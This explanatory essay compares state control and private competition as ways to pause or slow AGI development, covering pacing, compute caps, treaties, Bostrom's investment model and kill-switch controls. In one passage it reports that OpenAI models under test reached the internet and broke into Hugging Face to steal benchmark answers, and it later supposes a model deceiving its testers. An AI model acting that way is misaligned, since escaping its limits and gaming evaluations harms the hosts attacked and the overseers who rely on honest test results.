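# Whether AGI development could be paused or slowed more easily under state control or private competition

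## What a slowdown is and who could order one

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work. Frontier developers are the companies or public bodies that build the most capable AI models of their time. A slowdown of AGI development is any deliberate reduction in how fast those models improve. People who want a slowdown mostly want it so that safety work can catch up. Even if they are right, whether anyone could bring one about may depend on whether the laboratories are owned or directed by a state or run by private companies that compete under law.

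Suppose the people in charge wanted frontier AI to advance more slowly in 2027 than in 2026. Who would have to agree, and could they make the slowdown last?

Amodei (2026), the head of Anthropic, a leading American developer, proposes three steps in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. First, a company can act alone by letting in embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors with continuing, employee-like access to its work. Second, frontier developers in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Some of this would need government support, partly because antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors. Third, democratic governments would seek an understanding with authoritarian ones, as far as each side can check what the other is doing. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, doubts that the industry should be choosing the pace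 at all. Karpf points out that Anthropic is winning the race Amodei proposes to slow and is preparing to sell shares to the public.

### Pauses, slowdowns, caps and treaties

A pause stops a defined kind of development altogether for a time. The best-known proposal is an open letter that the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published in March 2023. Its signatories asked every laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months, but no leading developer did. The proposal would have allowed all other AI research to continue.

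A slowdown can also mean that development continues at a lower speed, which companies in 2026 call "pacing". In a small-scale example, Anthropic will wait 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to help build later ones, and may lengthen the wait over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). The aim is to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and build their own more capable successors. If a company finished a new model every 60 days, a 14-day wait would lengthen each cycle by a little under a quarter, or by less if its staff kept working with the older model in the meantime.

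Anthropic has also pushed its next model back six weeks to January 2027, a delay that Amodei called "very substantial" (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*). Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, describes it as a delay in training. A company that only postpones a release can still use the finished model internally, including to build the next one, so customers would see a slowdown while frontier development continued as before.

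Many people who favour pacing reject a pause. Martin, in *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, finds a "collective fatalism" in the industry, the belief that if the technology can be invented, someone eventually will invent it, so an indefinite pause is impractical and the most one can do is slow development. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons are that authoritarian states must not get there first, that AI will bring great benefits, and that careful developers can build it safely. These are mostly reasons to think a pause is undesirable, and they do little to show that it is infeasible.

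Compute is the computing power used to train or run AI, measured in operations or chips. A compute cap limits how much can go into one training run or how much one developer may hold. For example, a law could forbid any training run above 10^27 operations (a one followed by 27 zeros). Governments have already set compute thresholds that impose duties on developers without limiting the size of their models. The European Union's AI Act presumes that any general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses a systemic risk, and puts extra duties on its developer. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required American developers to report training runs above 10^26 operations, until President Trump revoked it in January 2025. A cap would slow progress without ending it, since researchers keep finding ways to get more capability out of the same number of operations.

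The most demanding form of restraint is an international agreement with verification, in which each party has some way to check that the others comply. The United States and China might agree not to train models above a certain size, and might admit each other's inspectors to their largest data centres. The two governments are a long way from this. In September 2026 the White House took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomes in his sequel, but a hotline would not restrict AI development. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection from the RAND Corporation, a US research organization, shows broad agreement among its contributors that traditional arms control suits AGI badly. One reason it gives is that military and civilian AI are often the same thing, so inspectors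 would have to look into a state's military and economic secrets.

Progress can also slow without anyone deciding that it should. In *The Coming Data Center Slowdown Might be Good for AI Developers*, MacCarthy and Klaus (2026) expect data centre construction to slow because investors have come to doubt that revenue will match spending. They cite an estimate by the advisory firm Gartner that the industry will spend $7 trillion on infrastructure through 2030 and earn $3.6 trillion from it. Such a slump might delay AGI by more than a deliberate two-week pause would, but nobody chose it or promised to maintain it, and it would end when investment recovered. In what follows, "slowdown" means only restraint that somebody has decided on.

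### From light regulation to full nationalization

State control means that a government owns or runs frontier developers, or directs their work, rather than only regulating them. Several arrangements fall between ordinary regulation and ownership, and they differ in who can order a slowdown.

| Arrangement | What the government does | Who can order a slowdown |
|---|---|---|
| Light regulation | Sets duties, such as publishing risk assessments; developers need no permission to proceed | Each company for itself; the legislature, by passing a new law |
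| Licensing | Requires a permit before a developer trains or releases a model | The licensing agency, by refusing or delaying permits |
| Direction of contractors | Buys much of the work of private companies and steers it by contract | The contracting agency, for the work it pays for |
| Single national project | Leads one effort that absorbs or replaces the country's competing developers | The head of the project and the officials above |
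| Full nationalization | Owns the developers | The government, through budgets and appointments |

Most current American proposals belong near the top of the table. Amodei's sequel outlines a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier as a whole. The last two go well beyond light regulation. *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* (Siegler, August 2026) describes two schemes closer to licensing: a White House plan to vet frontier models before their wide release, and a standards body, first proposed by Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, that would test models from across the industry. Because a check before release does not restrict training, neither scheme would slow work inside a laboratory unless it were extended.

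Defence procurement is the familiar model for directing contractors. Private firms own the factories, and the Pentagon decides what it will buy and when a programme ends. Part-ownership is another arrangement between state control and private competition. In *US government could take stakes in major AI companies*, Deutscher (2026) reported this possibility in June. A minority stake would give the government a voice in a company's decisions, but the government could not order a halt without further rights.

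People usually compare a single national AGI project to the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. In *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), the research group Forethought expects AGI projects to work closely with the US government however many of them there are. On that view, the choice is between degrees of state involvement. Ackerman (2026) openly advocates full nationalization in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, regarding AI as a weapon of mass destruction and wanting it out of the hands of "oligarchs". The R Street Institute opposes this in *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) and says every major technological revolution eventually provokes such demands.

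Ownership and the number of projects are separate matters. Private contractors built and ran much of the Manhattan Project, which was a single government program. The US government owns two laboratories that design nuclear weapons, Los Alamos and Livermore, which have competed with each other since the 1950s. A government could therefore nationalize five AI companies and still have five rival projects. Forethought adds that teams within a single project may also race one another.

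### The United States and China in late 2026

Private companies compete to develop frontier AI in the United States. In March 2026, Ryan Baasch, a White House economic official, counted "at least five frontier AI labs" and called their leapfrogging a blessing, according to Bloomberg Law's *Antitrust Agencies Should Be Wary of AI Scrutiny, Official Says* (2026). The government's main instrument for steering them is an accord that President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed on September 29, 2026. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that the companies agreed to set up internal controls, have an independent auditor assess them, and form a board committee to read the auditors' reports. None of these measures sets a pace for AI development. The accord is voluntary,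 though its text leaves room for turning the steps into law later, and Trump called it "morally binding". *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president said the same day that the administration would rather work with AI companies than regulate them.

Each American company can slow its own development, but no federal statute sets a pace for all of them. Congress could pass one, and state legislatures could also act unless Congress bars them. Amodei wants any federal law to set minimum standards that states may exceed in most areas. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with him on this, though he considers Anthropic's own safety standards "woefully inadequate".

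China's leading models also come from companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI, which compete hard with one another. The party-state has more ways to pressure them than Washington has to pressure American firms. Since August 2023, a company that offers a chatbot to the Chinese public has had to put it through a security assessment and file its algorithm with the internet regulator. Company law requires firms to accommodate Communist Party organizations. State-backed funds hold small stakes with special rights in subsidiaries of Alibaba and of ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. In November 2020, regulators stopped the share sale of the payments company Ant Group two days before trading was due to begin.

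That episode is good evidence that Beijing can halt a private company's plans within days without owning the company. It is weaker evidence about AGI, since the Chinese leadership wanted to rein in Ant but may not want to rein in AI developers. China's system falls somewhere between licensing companies and directing contractors, which is short of full state control.

### Why few will slow down alone

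Suppose two developers both believe that slower progress would be safer, and each would rather that both slowed down than that both raced. If only one slows down, it loses customers and investors to the other, and the danger arrives almost as soon. If its rival slows down, it can gain a valuable lead by carrying on. Each does better by continuing whatever the other does, so both race although neither wanted to. This is a collective action problem, known in its two-player form as the prisoner's dilemma. Martin thinks that Anthropic and OpenAI see themselves in this position, each unwilling to hold back without some assurance that the other will not take advantage. Governments face the same problem with one another, with military and economic power at stake as well as market share. The problem is milder if a developer fears that winning the race would be a disaster for itself too, because it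 then has no use for the lead and will stop once it trusts the others to stop. Good information about rivals may be enough to solve this milder problem, but the prisoner's dilemma also calls for penalties.

### Four tests of feasibility

A feasible slowdown has to meet four conditions:

- Someone with the authority to adopt it does so, and soon enough for it to matter.
- It binds everyone who matters, which means everyone who could reach the restricted capabilities while it lasts.
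- Others notice breaches in time to respond, including a breakout, which is a secret or open return to forbidden development.
- It survives pressure to resume, from investors, voters, generals or the developers' own staff.

Anthropic's 14-day wait meets the first condition well, since one company could adopt it without anyone else's agreement, but it binds only Anthropic. The company has begun to work with embedded evaluators, who could notice if it cheated, though its management can still abandon the policy. An agreement between the United States and China would cover far more of the frontier but be far harder to conclude.

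The developers that a slowdown would need to cover also change over time. Restraining the five or six largest might suffice for some months, until the companies behind them caught up. Including those companies would be difficult because they have a reason to fight a slowdown. *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger* (Allyn, 2026) reports critics' fear that it would entrench the leaders just as many others are trying to reach them.

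Pressure to end a slowdown would start early. Martin notes that AI stocks fell in the week after the heads of the leading companies called for slower progress. Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to go public at valuations above a trillion dollars, and he cites a projection that AI capital spending could reach 2.5 percent of US economic output in 2027. A government that ordered a slowdown would have to answer for the damage to that investment, whether it owned the laboratories or only licensed them.

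## The case that state control makes a slowdown easier

Supporters of state control argue that putting all of a country's AGI work under one authority would solve the collective action problem there by removing developers' reason to race each other. They add that a public project would not have to satisfy investors, and that it could slow its own work without the antitrust risk that companies might face if they agreed to slow down together. They also argue that a government can protect models from foreign spies better than a company can, which would make it harder for a rival to use a pause to catch up with stolen copies, and that a state running the work can promise other states how it will behave.

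However, some of the people who want such a project want it for speed. The best-known argument of this kind is *IV. The Project*, a chapter of the 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness* by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. He expects some form of government AGI project by 2027 or 2028. The laboratories might merge more or less voluntarily, in a joint venture with the big cloud companies, and work for the Pentagon much as Boeing and Lockheed Martin do. He presents this mainly as a prediction, though he also thinks it is the only sane option. Whoever leads the project will have "to build AGI, and to build it fast". In his account, the project could exercise restraint once it was safely ahead.

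### One decision instead of five

In a brief discussion of restraint, Aschenbrenner writes that as AI begins to improve itself, the West may want to "spend some of our lead", which means using the months it is ahead of China for safety work. Private laboratories would have to coordinate to do that, and competition might push them all to keep racing instead. He imagines someone deciding whether to delay the next training run by three months because the safety measurements look ambiguous. If five companies each faced that decision, any one of them could undermine the other four's restraint by going ahead, whereas a single project would decide through one chain of command.

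The AI laboratories seem to accept much of this. Fortune (2026) reported in July that OpenAI models under test had reached the open internet and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to steal the answers to a benchmark. Afterwards the laboratories wanted the government to step in, and experts attributed this to the difficulty of slowing down alone.

Requiring every developer to agree can make a pause much less likely. If five developers would each accept a pause with probability 0.8, and they decide independently, the chance that all five accept is 0.8^5, or about 0.33. A government with the only project needs only its own consent, so it is more likely to pause whenever its probability of accepting exceeds 0.33, even if it is far more reluctant than any one of the companies. The result is sensitive to the starting figure. The chance that all five accept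 rises to 0.77 if each would accept with probability 0.95, and falls to 0.03 if each would accept with probability 0.5.

The companies do not decide entirely independently, though, because they follow the same news and watch one another's test results. The Hugging Face break-in alarmed several of them at once. By September, OpenAI was asking for restraint, as Curi, Mills and Fried (2026) report in *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race*. Suppose an alarming incident has a 75 percent chance of happening, and each company would accept a pause with probability 0.95 after an incident and 0.35 without one. Each company's overall willingness is still 0.8, but the chance that all five accept rises to about 0.58, because they tend to accept on the same occasions. If they always made the same choice, that chance would be 0.8, and a government would be more likely to pause only if it were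 more willing than the typical company.

Dependence between the companies' decisions can also make agreement less likely, because a company that expects its rivals to stop has more to gain by carrying on. In the extreme case, exactly one of the five refuses each time, and each is equally likely to be the one. Every company then accepts 80 percent of the time, but the five never all agree.

The example also gives every company a veto, but a legislature could remove it by passing one law that binds all five. The figure of 0.33 would then no longer matter, and the question would be whether a government is more willing to stop private companies or a project of its own. Public ownership might still save time. A president's order to the head of a public project could take effect the same day, whereas a new statute has to pass both houses of Congress and may be challenged in court. But a licensing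 agency that already had the power to refuse permits could act nearly as fast. The arithmetic therefore supports public authority over voluntary consent much more strongly than it supports public ownership over regulation.

Neither arrangement covers foreign developers. If a pause also needs China's consent, and China has a 50% chance of agreeing, the chance of success halves for both the five companies and the single government. China's position would change which arrangement makes a pause more likely only if its decision depended on who ran American AGI development.

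A government is also less of a single decision-maker than the argument requires. In AI 2027, a 2025 scenario by the nonprofit AI Futures Project, a committee of company leaders and government officials decides whether to slow down or race on. Such a committee's decision rule may matter more than its size. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, recommends checkpoints at which a project must show that going further is safe, and a board with legal authority from Congress to refuse permission. Requiring consent to continue makes stopping easier. If five board members all had to approve the next training run, and each had an independent 80% chance of doing so, the run would go ahead only about a third of the time.

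### Investors and antitrust law

A public project has no share price to protect. A treasury could keep paying researchers while data centres sat idle for a year, but the same pause might bankrupt a company that had borrowed to build them. Aschenbrenner regards the laboratories as startups "with all the usual commercial incentives" and doubts that anyone should rely on their promises to do what is necessary when the time comes. Ackerman, who wants to nationalize the laboratories, says a bill drafted by Anthropic would have regulators block a model only if it threatened to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or to cause more than $1 billion of damage. Whether or not that threshold is right, companies with investors have a reason to want a high one.

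*If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026) proposes that, if the companies fail financially, the government should take them into public ownership and turn them into national laboratories under democratic control to preserve their benefit to the public. By then, investors would already have stopped funding rapid development, and the state would be rescuing the work more than restraining it.

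Public funding also creates pressure for financial returns. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) describes a project in which member governments buy equity and share the profits, and companies can buy non-voting equity. According to the paper, the largest training run will cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade if current trends continue. Finance ministries that had paid for part of such a run would want to know when to expect a return, even if they could wait longer than a venture capitalist.

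Under antitrust law, a court may treat an agreement among five competitors to hold back as a conspiracy at their customers' expense. A single organisation that slows its own work has nobody to conspire with. Government bodies have further protection. In 2004 the US Supreme Court held that the Postal Service, as part of the government, is not subject to antitrust liability. This helps a publicly owned project more than the contracting arrangement that Aschenbrenner expects, in which separate companies might survive and need an exemption. The companies also could not easily merge into one project without the state's help because, as Forethought notes, the law puts strong pressure on monopolies.

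### Keeping a lead long enough to spend it

Theft can undo a pause. Suppose an American project is nine months ahead of its Chinese rival and stops for six. It should resume with a three-month lead. But if Chinese intelligence copies its latest model on the first day of the pause, the lead is gone, and the Chinese project can continue from where the Americans stopped.

Aschenbrenner argues that security alone is almost enough to require a government project. He says a laboratory would need extreme vetting and constant monitoring of its staff, secure workplaces and physical protection for its data centres to resist the full effort of Chinese intelligence, and only the government can provide some of this. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a RAND report that concluded that, without government help, a developer may be unable to stop determined states from stealing its model weights, the numbers that make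 up a trained model.

The government could help with security without owning the companies, though. Forethought sees no reason in principle why the US government could not secure several companies, or require them to secure themselves. It agrees that one project would probably be harder to steal from, because it would have fewer security systems and more money to defend them. But a single national project would also attract more serious attacks, perhaps earlier, and a very large one might have more people and buildings to protect than several smaller ones combined. Forethought is unsure whether centralizing would make theft less likely overall.

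A project that steals a model also needs compute to improve it. In AI 2027, the Chinese project runs a stolen American model but advances at only half the American leader's pace, mainly because it has 10 percent of the world's compute and the leader has 20 percent. The Chinese project therefore stays behind as long as the American one keeps moving, but it would narrow the gap during an American pause.

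### What one state can promise another

State control gives a government an advantage when it has to negotiate a slowdown quickly, because a government that runs AGI development can offer to stop it and order its own staff to comply. If it only regulates the work, it has to promise what private companies will do, and they may sue, lobby or move abroad.

However, the bargains Aschenbrenner proposes would not slow the United States. One is modelled on the Quebec Agreement of 1943, in which Churchill and Roosevelt pooled their countries' work on the atomic bomb. Democracies would likewise pool their work on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. The other resembles the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Other countries would give up their own superintelligence projects in return for a share of the peaceful benefits and a promise that nobody would use the technology to attack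 them. The American-led project would continue while the countries that accepted the offer held back.

A state also doesn't have to own an industry to make promises about it. The Montreal Protocol phased out chlorofluorocarbons, which damaged the ozone layer, even though private companies made most of them. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) cites the protocol as a precedent for AI. The comparison is imperfect because the manufacturers had substitutes to sell, and a developer that stops training frontier models may not. Still, it shows that governments can bind private producers through a treaty. Making the promise believable is a separate problem. Kreps and colleagues warn that inspectors would have to see secrets, and moving the laboratories into a defence project would probably add to them.

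### One project for the world

A project shared by many governments could deal with developers abroad as well as at home. OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), by Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, suggested that major governments could set up a project for many existing efforts to join, or that the world could agree to limit how much frontier capability grows each year, backed by a new international body. The second option would slow development without changing ownership. The three thought it unwise to try to stop superintelligence altogether, because doing so would require something like a global surveillance regime and might still fail.

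MAGIC is the proposal most clearly designed for restraint. Hausenloy and colleagues would make it the only institution in the world allowed to train advanced AI. They suggest banning all other training runs above 10^24 operations, a tenth of the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk. Member states would require cloud companies to block these runs. Inside MAGIC, researchers would begin with models no more capable than existing ones and try to make them provably safe. They would slowly move on to stronger models if they succeeded, and otherwise stop building and wait for new evidence or a breakthrough. The paper explicitly leaves aside whether this is politically feasible.

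*Taking control* (2023) pairs the MAGIC consortium with a global compute cap, so that the consortium's researchers don't have to race other developers. Most of the slowdown would come from the cap, which would hold back developers even without MAGIC. But MAGIC may make governments more willing to accept the cap by giving them a share in any safe AI that eventually emerges.

*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) also considers using a joint project to resume frontier work after an agreement has stopped it. The signatories would resume together, at a pace they chose, while everyone else remained under the original restrictions. The paper warns that this would take a "perhaps unprecedented level" of coordination between states. If the halt could end only once a particular state had joined, that state could prolong it by staying out.

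Forethought's version, which it calls "Intelsat for AGI", would include fewer countries to make American consent more likely. The founders would be the United States, its four closest intelligence partners and countries essential to the chip supply chain, such as the Netherlands and Japan. China could join later. Members would need the project's approval for any outside training run above 10^27 operations. According to the paper, the resulting monopoly should provide "breathing space" to slow down, and being able to pause for even a few months at a time could be hugely valuable. Leaders of all the founding countries would have access to kill switches in the data centres. The switches are meant to keep the United States from seizing the project, but they could presumably also enforce a pause. With 52 percent of the votes, the United States could decide most questions by itself.

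The model for this, Intelsat, was an international organisation set up in the 1960s to run communications satellites. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* reports that it faced competition from domestic satellite systems in the 1970s, regional ones in the 1980s and fibre-optic cables in the 1990s, and was privatised in 2001. An AGI project that could pause only because it had no competitors would likewise lose that freedom once competitors appeared.

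### Speed, delay and stopping on purpose

A single project might well reach dangerous capabilities sooner, because it would pool compute that several companies now hold separately. In AI 2027, the White House draws up a plan to give trailing companies' data centres to the leader, which would raise its share of the world's compute from 20 to 50 percent. The plan is meant to protect the American lead and would rely on the Defense Production Act, which lets the president direct industry for national defence. Forethought's international project would fund training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than otherwise. The paper acknowledges that this would make AGI arrive sooner, but "gladly" accepts this in exchange for more control, including "the ability to stop and start".

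Forethought explained the reasoning behind that trade in an earlier paper on a single Western project. A larger lead over China gives the United States more time to pause later, and the best time to pause is between human-level AI and superintelligence. Suppose China would reach some dangerous capability in month 24. If separate American companies reached it in month 18, they would have six months to work on safety before China caught up. A pooled project that reached it in month 14 would have ten months.

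China's date has not moved, so the total time before both countries have the capability is unchanged. Researchers get four more months to study the dangerous system itself, but four fewer to prepare before it exists. If China responds by pooling its own compute and arrives in month 20, the American lead shrinks back to six months, and both countries get the capability four months earlier than they would have without pooling.

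Other effects would slow a single project down. Forethought expects more bureaucracy and less innovation, and thinks China might retaliate, for example by blockading Taiwan, the source of most advanced chips. It does not know whether these effects would outweigh the speedup from pooled compute. It also suspects that pausing at the crucial moment would be politically harder for a project founded to beat China.

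Bureaucratic delay should not count in favour of state control here, because nobody chooses when it happens. In Aschenbrenner's account of the atomic bomb, the physicist Enrico Fermi received only $6,000 for his research after Einstein's letter to President Roosevelt in 1939, and his colleague Leo Szilard believed that official slowness delayed the project by at least a year. The delay came at the beginning, before there was a bomb that called for caution, and ended once the government committed itself in December 1941. Bureaucracy can also delay safety research or an order to stop.

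A deliberate halt takes preparation. Hastings-Woodhouse takes no position on whether the United States should centralize AGI development, but recommends that any government project define in advance which risks require a halt, and let technical staff as well as leaders call an emergency pause. Staff would report dangerous capabilities as soon as they appeared, and again whenever training compute had grown by a set amount. CRITIC, the American system for urgent intelligence, is a precedent for fast warnings. In its first year, it cut the time critical news took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. Congress could also require much of this from private companies.

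A real project might not include these safeguards. As Hastings-Woodhouse notes, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called in 2024 for a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. The safeguards depend on leaders being willing to give up that goal if they learn they cannot reach it safely.

Some of the strongest supporters of a slowdown reject a national project. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, written for the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Barnett and Scher (2025) argue that the world should build the means to halt frontier AI and eventually use them. They say a US national project would have a centralized ability to impose safeguards, but they still expect an arms race and rate the risk of losing control of AI as high, as they do under light regulation. The AI Futures Project now hopes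 to delay superintelligence until 2040 through a verified agreement between the United States and China. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the group's plan would have "multiple companies across multiple countries" advancing slowly and openly, partly because the group does not want so much power in one place.

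## The case that private development under public rules makes a slowdown easier

A government with the legal power to stop AGI work may still decline to use it. People who favour private development under public rules think a government would stop somebody else's project more readily than its own. A regulator can judge a company's work without having to defend it, whereas a government that owns the work has staked its money, military plans and reputation on it. They also expect a state project to be secret, so employees, journalists, courts and rivals who might otherwise call for a halt would know too little to do so.

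### Stopping somebody else's project

Suppose tests suggest that a new model is deceiving its testers, and an official must decide whether to halt training. If a company owns the model, its shareholders bear most of the cost of a halt. But if the official's own department owns it, a halt means telling the president and Congress that a programme they paid for is in trouble, and perhaps losing part of next year's budget. Staff whose careers depend on the programme will ask for another month. A leader who has promised that the country will be first will be embarrassed to stop.

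Government ownership can also make a pause more expensive for the state. The US federal corporate tax rate is 21 percent, so a pause that cost private AI companies $100 billion in taxable profit would cost the Treasury about $21 billion in corporate tax. If the government owned the companies, it would lose the whole $100 billion. Lost taxes on wages and share gains would narrow the gap. A military project that sold nothing would have no profit to lose, so the comparison applies mainly to a nationalized industry that still sold to customers.

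Private ownership does less to reduce military motives for advancing AI. A defence department may want better AI just as much when it buys from a contractor as when it runs the laboratory.

Regulators may also lean towards caution because the public tends to blame an agency more for approving a product that kills people than for delaying one that would have helped them. Critics of drug regulation have long complained that this makes agencies too slow. Someone who wants AI to slow down might welcome the same bias in an AI agency, as long as the agency had no stake in the technology.

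### Who would know enough to object

Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, points out that only a handful of congressional leaders knew the Manhattan Project existed, and that even Vice President Truman did not learn of it until after Roosevelt's death. The other members of Congress had no chance to object. Bostrom, a philosopher known for his work on superintelligence, expects more openness from a company operating under ordinary civilian law than from a project run by the security services.

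Employees of private laboratories can speak in public about slowing down. Fortune reported in July that researchers at several AI companies had asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of pacing automated AI research. Scientists who revealed the same worries about a classified project could lose their security clearances or face prosecution. They could take their concerns to an inspector general or a congressional committee, but the public might never hear about them.

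Rival companies have the expertise to find faults in one another's models and a commercial reason to publicise them. Forethought warns that merging the companies into a single project would leave fewer people with both the skill and the incentive to expose malpractice. A single project could have formal checks, such as outside reviewers, but its leaders could later weaken them, whereas a company cannot choose to have no competitors.

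Companies keep secrets too. Outsiders mostly learn about a frontier model when its developer chooses to tell them, and a company may use a model internally for months before announcing it. A civilian state project could publish more than private laboratories do now, just as NASA published much of its work on the Moon landings. But a government that took over AI development because it feared Chinese spies would probably publish less.

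### A project founded to beat China

Forethought argues that the reasons a government gives for creating a single AGI project could make a later pause harder to defend. If the government persuaded the public to fund the project by warning that China must not reach AGI first, it would also strengthen the case for racing. This could happen even if pooling compute had given the project a bigger lead. A president who had spent three years warning about defeat would have to explain why the American project had paused while the Chinese one caught up.

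A project might therefore have more time to pause but be less willing to do so, even between human-level AI and superintelligence, when Forethought thinks a pause would help most.

China might also respond by centralizing its own AGI work, which could cancel the gain in the American lead, or leave the lead smaller than before if China turned out to be better at centralizing. Forethought's best guess is that racing between the two countries would intensify. But it acknowledges that China might lack the compute to speed up much, or that the American merger might go surprisingly well, and in either case the American lead would grow. Nobody can test this in advance, and China might centralize for reasons unrelated to American policy.

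Keeping several projects would not stop American companies from racing each other. Forethought thinks governments could feasibly regulate the worst effects of racing, for example by requiring a central body's approval before anyone trains a significantly more capable model. Companies might also compete to look safer than their rivals, by publishing safety research or building more reliable systems, if customers can tell the difference. Forethought lists the failure of such regulation among the main ways it could be wrong, since good rules are hard to write for such a new field.

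Forethought leans against centralization, but mainly because it fears that a single project would concentrate too much power and make a coup easier. It describes its paper as a rough research note and thinks the difference between a good and a bad version of either arrangement matters more than which arrangement is chosen. Its argument about pausing gives private development some support, but that argument is a political prediction that no one has yet been able to check.

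### Bostrom's open global investment model

Under Bostrom's model, one or more companies would develop AGI, people and governments around the world could buy shares in them, and the host government would set the rules. In his main example, a single American company has several classes of shares, with between one and 1,000 votes per share. Foreign governments, including rivals of the United States, could invest, perhaps with a limit of 20 percent per country. The US government would promise not to nationalize the company, force foreign shareholders to sell or impose punitive taxes. It could still block unsafe products, and could stop work on more advanced models until the company met safety and security standards.

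Bostrom describes the result as a kind of "dual veto", because the company and the government would both have significant power. This could mean that either one can stop development. If each had an independent 40 percent chance of halting it after a warning, the chance that at least one did so would be 1 − 0.6², or 64 percent, compared with 40 percent for a government that owned the project.

The calculation works only if there is one company. If there were five, only the government could halt them all. Bostrom takes no position on whether there should be one company or several, but notes that the government could suppress competition by licensing only one. This would give the government much of the control that supporters of a national project want, without public ownership.

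Foreign shareholders might also make a slowdown easier. A Chinese fund that owned part of the leading American developer would profit from its success, so China might feel less need to race it. Bostrom admits that this would not make rivals give up their own projects today, but he thinks it could be enough to persuade them if everyone came to see racing as extremely dangerous. He also considers it possible that China would close its own projects for a joint intergovernmental one but not for an American company.

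To protect investors from an American seizure, Bostrom suggests that data centres could need signed messages from several countries to keep running. If nine countries held keys and the data centres needed messages from at least four, any six countries could shut them down by withholding their messages, because only three would still arrive. Like the kill switches in Forethought's international project, this mechanism could also enforce a pause.

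But the model would also give many powerful people a reason to oppose a pause. Bostrom wants wealthy and influential people to invest so that they will resist expropriation, and they might resist a long halt just as strongly. They could argue in court that an indefinite halt amounted to expropriation and broke the government's promises.

Public rules may also be too slow. Bostrom expects ordinary regulation to fall behind if AI moves quickly from human level to superintelligence, just as no one could manage a military campaign by issuing regulations. He suggests placing government staff inside the company, creating a permanent oversight board or even forming a public-private partnership. Each would help officials act in time, but the more they helped run the company, the less independent they would be as regulators.

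### The Atomic Energy Commission

The US Atomic Energy Commission is a well-documented example of a public body that both promoted and regulated a dangerous technology. Congress created it in 1946 and put it in charge of nuclear weapons, then in 1954 also told it to encourage private nuclear power and protect the public from the hazards.

According to the official history of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which later took over the regulatory work of the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), reactor orders rose from four in 1965 to 31 in 1967. Between 1965 and 1970, the AEC's regulatory staff grew by about 50 percent and its caseload by about 600 percent, so each employee had nearly five times as much work. The average wait for a construction permit rose from about a year to more than 18 months, and utilities complained bitterly.

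The new reactors were much larger than the ones already running. Experts worried that if a large reactor lost its cooling water and the emergency cooling also failed, molten fuel might breach the containment building. The AEC needed to find out whether emergency cooling worked, but it diverted money from this research to the fast breeder reactor, which produces more fuel than it uses. Glenn Seaborg, the AEC's chairman, called the breeder "a priority national goal".

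In late 1970 and early 1971, researchers in Idaho tested emergency cooling on a small model of a reactor. About 90 percent of the emergency coolant flowed out through the break without reaching the core. The model's core was only 9 inches long, compared with 144 inches in a power reactor, so the tests did not prove that real systems would fail. But the AEC tried to keep the results from the public and withheld them from the congressional committee that oversaw it. At the time, Seaborg was seeking President Nixon's support for the breeder reactor, and utilities wanted faster licensing. The AEC published interim cooling standards before its own task force had finished studying the problem.

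News of the tests came out anyway. Critics called for a halt to licensing and the closure of the 11 plants then operating, and scientists at the AEC's own laboratories shared some of the critics' doubts about the standards. Although 135 days of hearings led to small but important changes, the AEC kept the plants open.

Outsiders had more success in court. In July 1971, a federal appeals court ruled that the AEC's licensing procedures made "a mockery" of a new environmental law, in a case about Calvert Cliffs, a power plant that a private utility was building in Maryland. In November, the same court refused to stop Cannikin, the AEC's own underground nuclear test in Alaska. According to the Environmental Law Reporter's *Committee for Nuclear Responsibility v. Seaborg* (1971), the judges had substantial doubts about the AEC's environmental statement but thought the question too complex to settle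 in the time available, and they gave more weight to the possible harm to national security. The Supreme Court also refused to delay the test, with three justices dissenting (Environmental Law Reporter, *Committee for Nuclear Responsibility v. Schlesinger*, 1971).

The two cases fit the claim that courts are more willing to restrain private projects than state ones. But the cases differed in more than ownership, since one concerned a weapons test due within days and the other a power plant. Judges might also defer to a private AGI developer with military customers as much as they did to the AEC over Cannikin.

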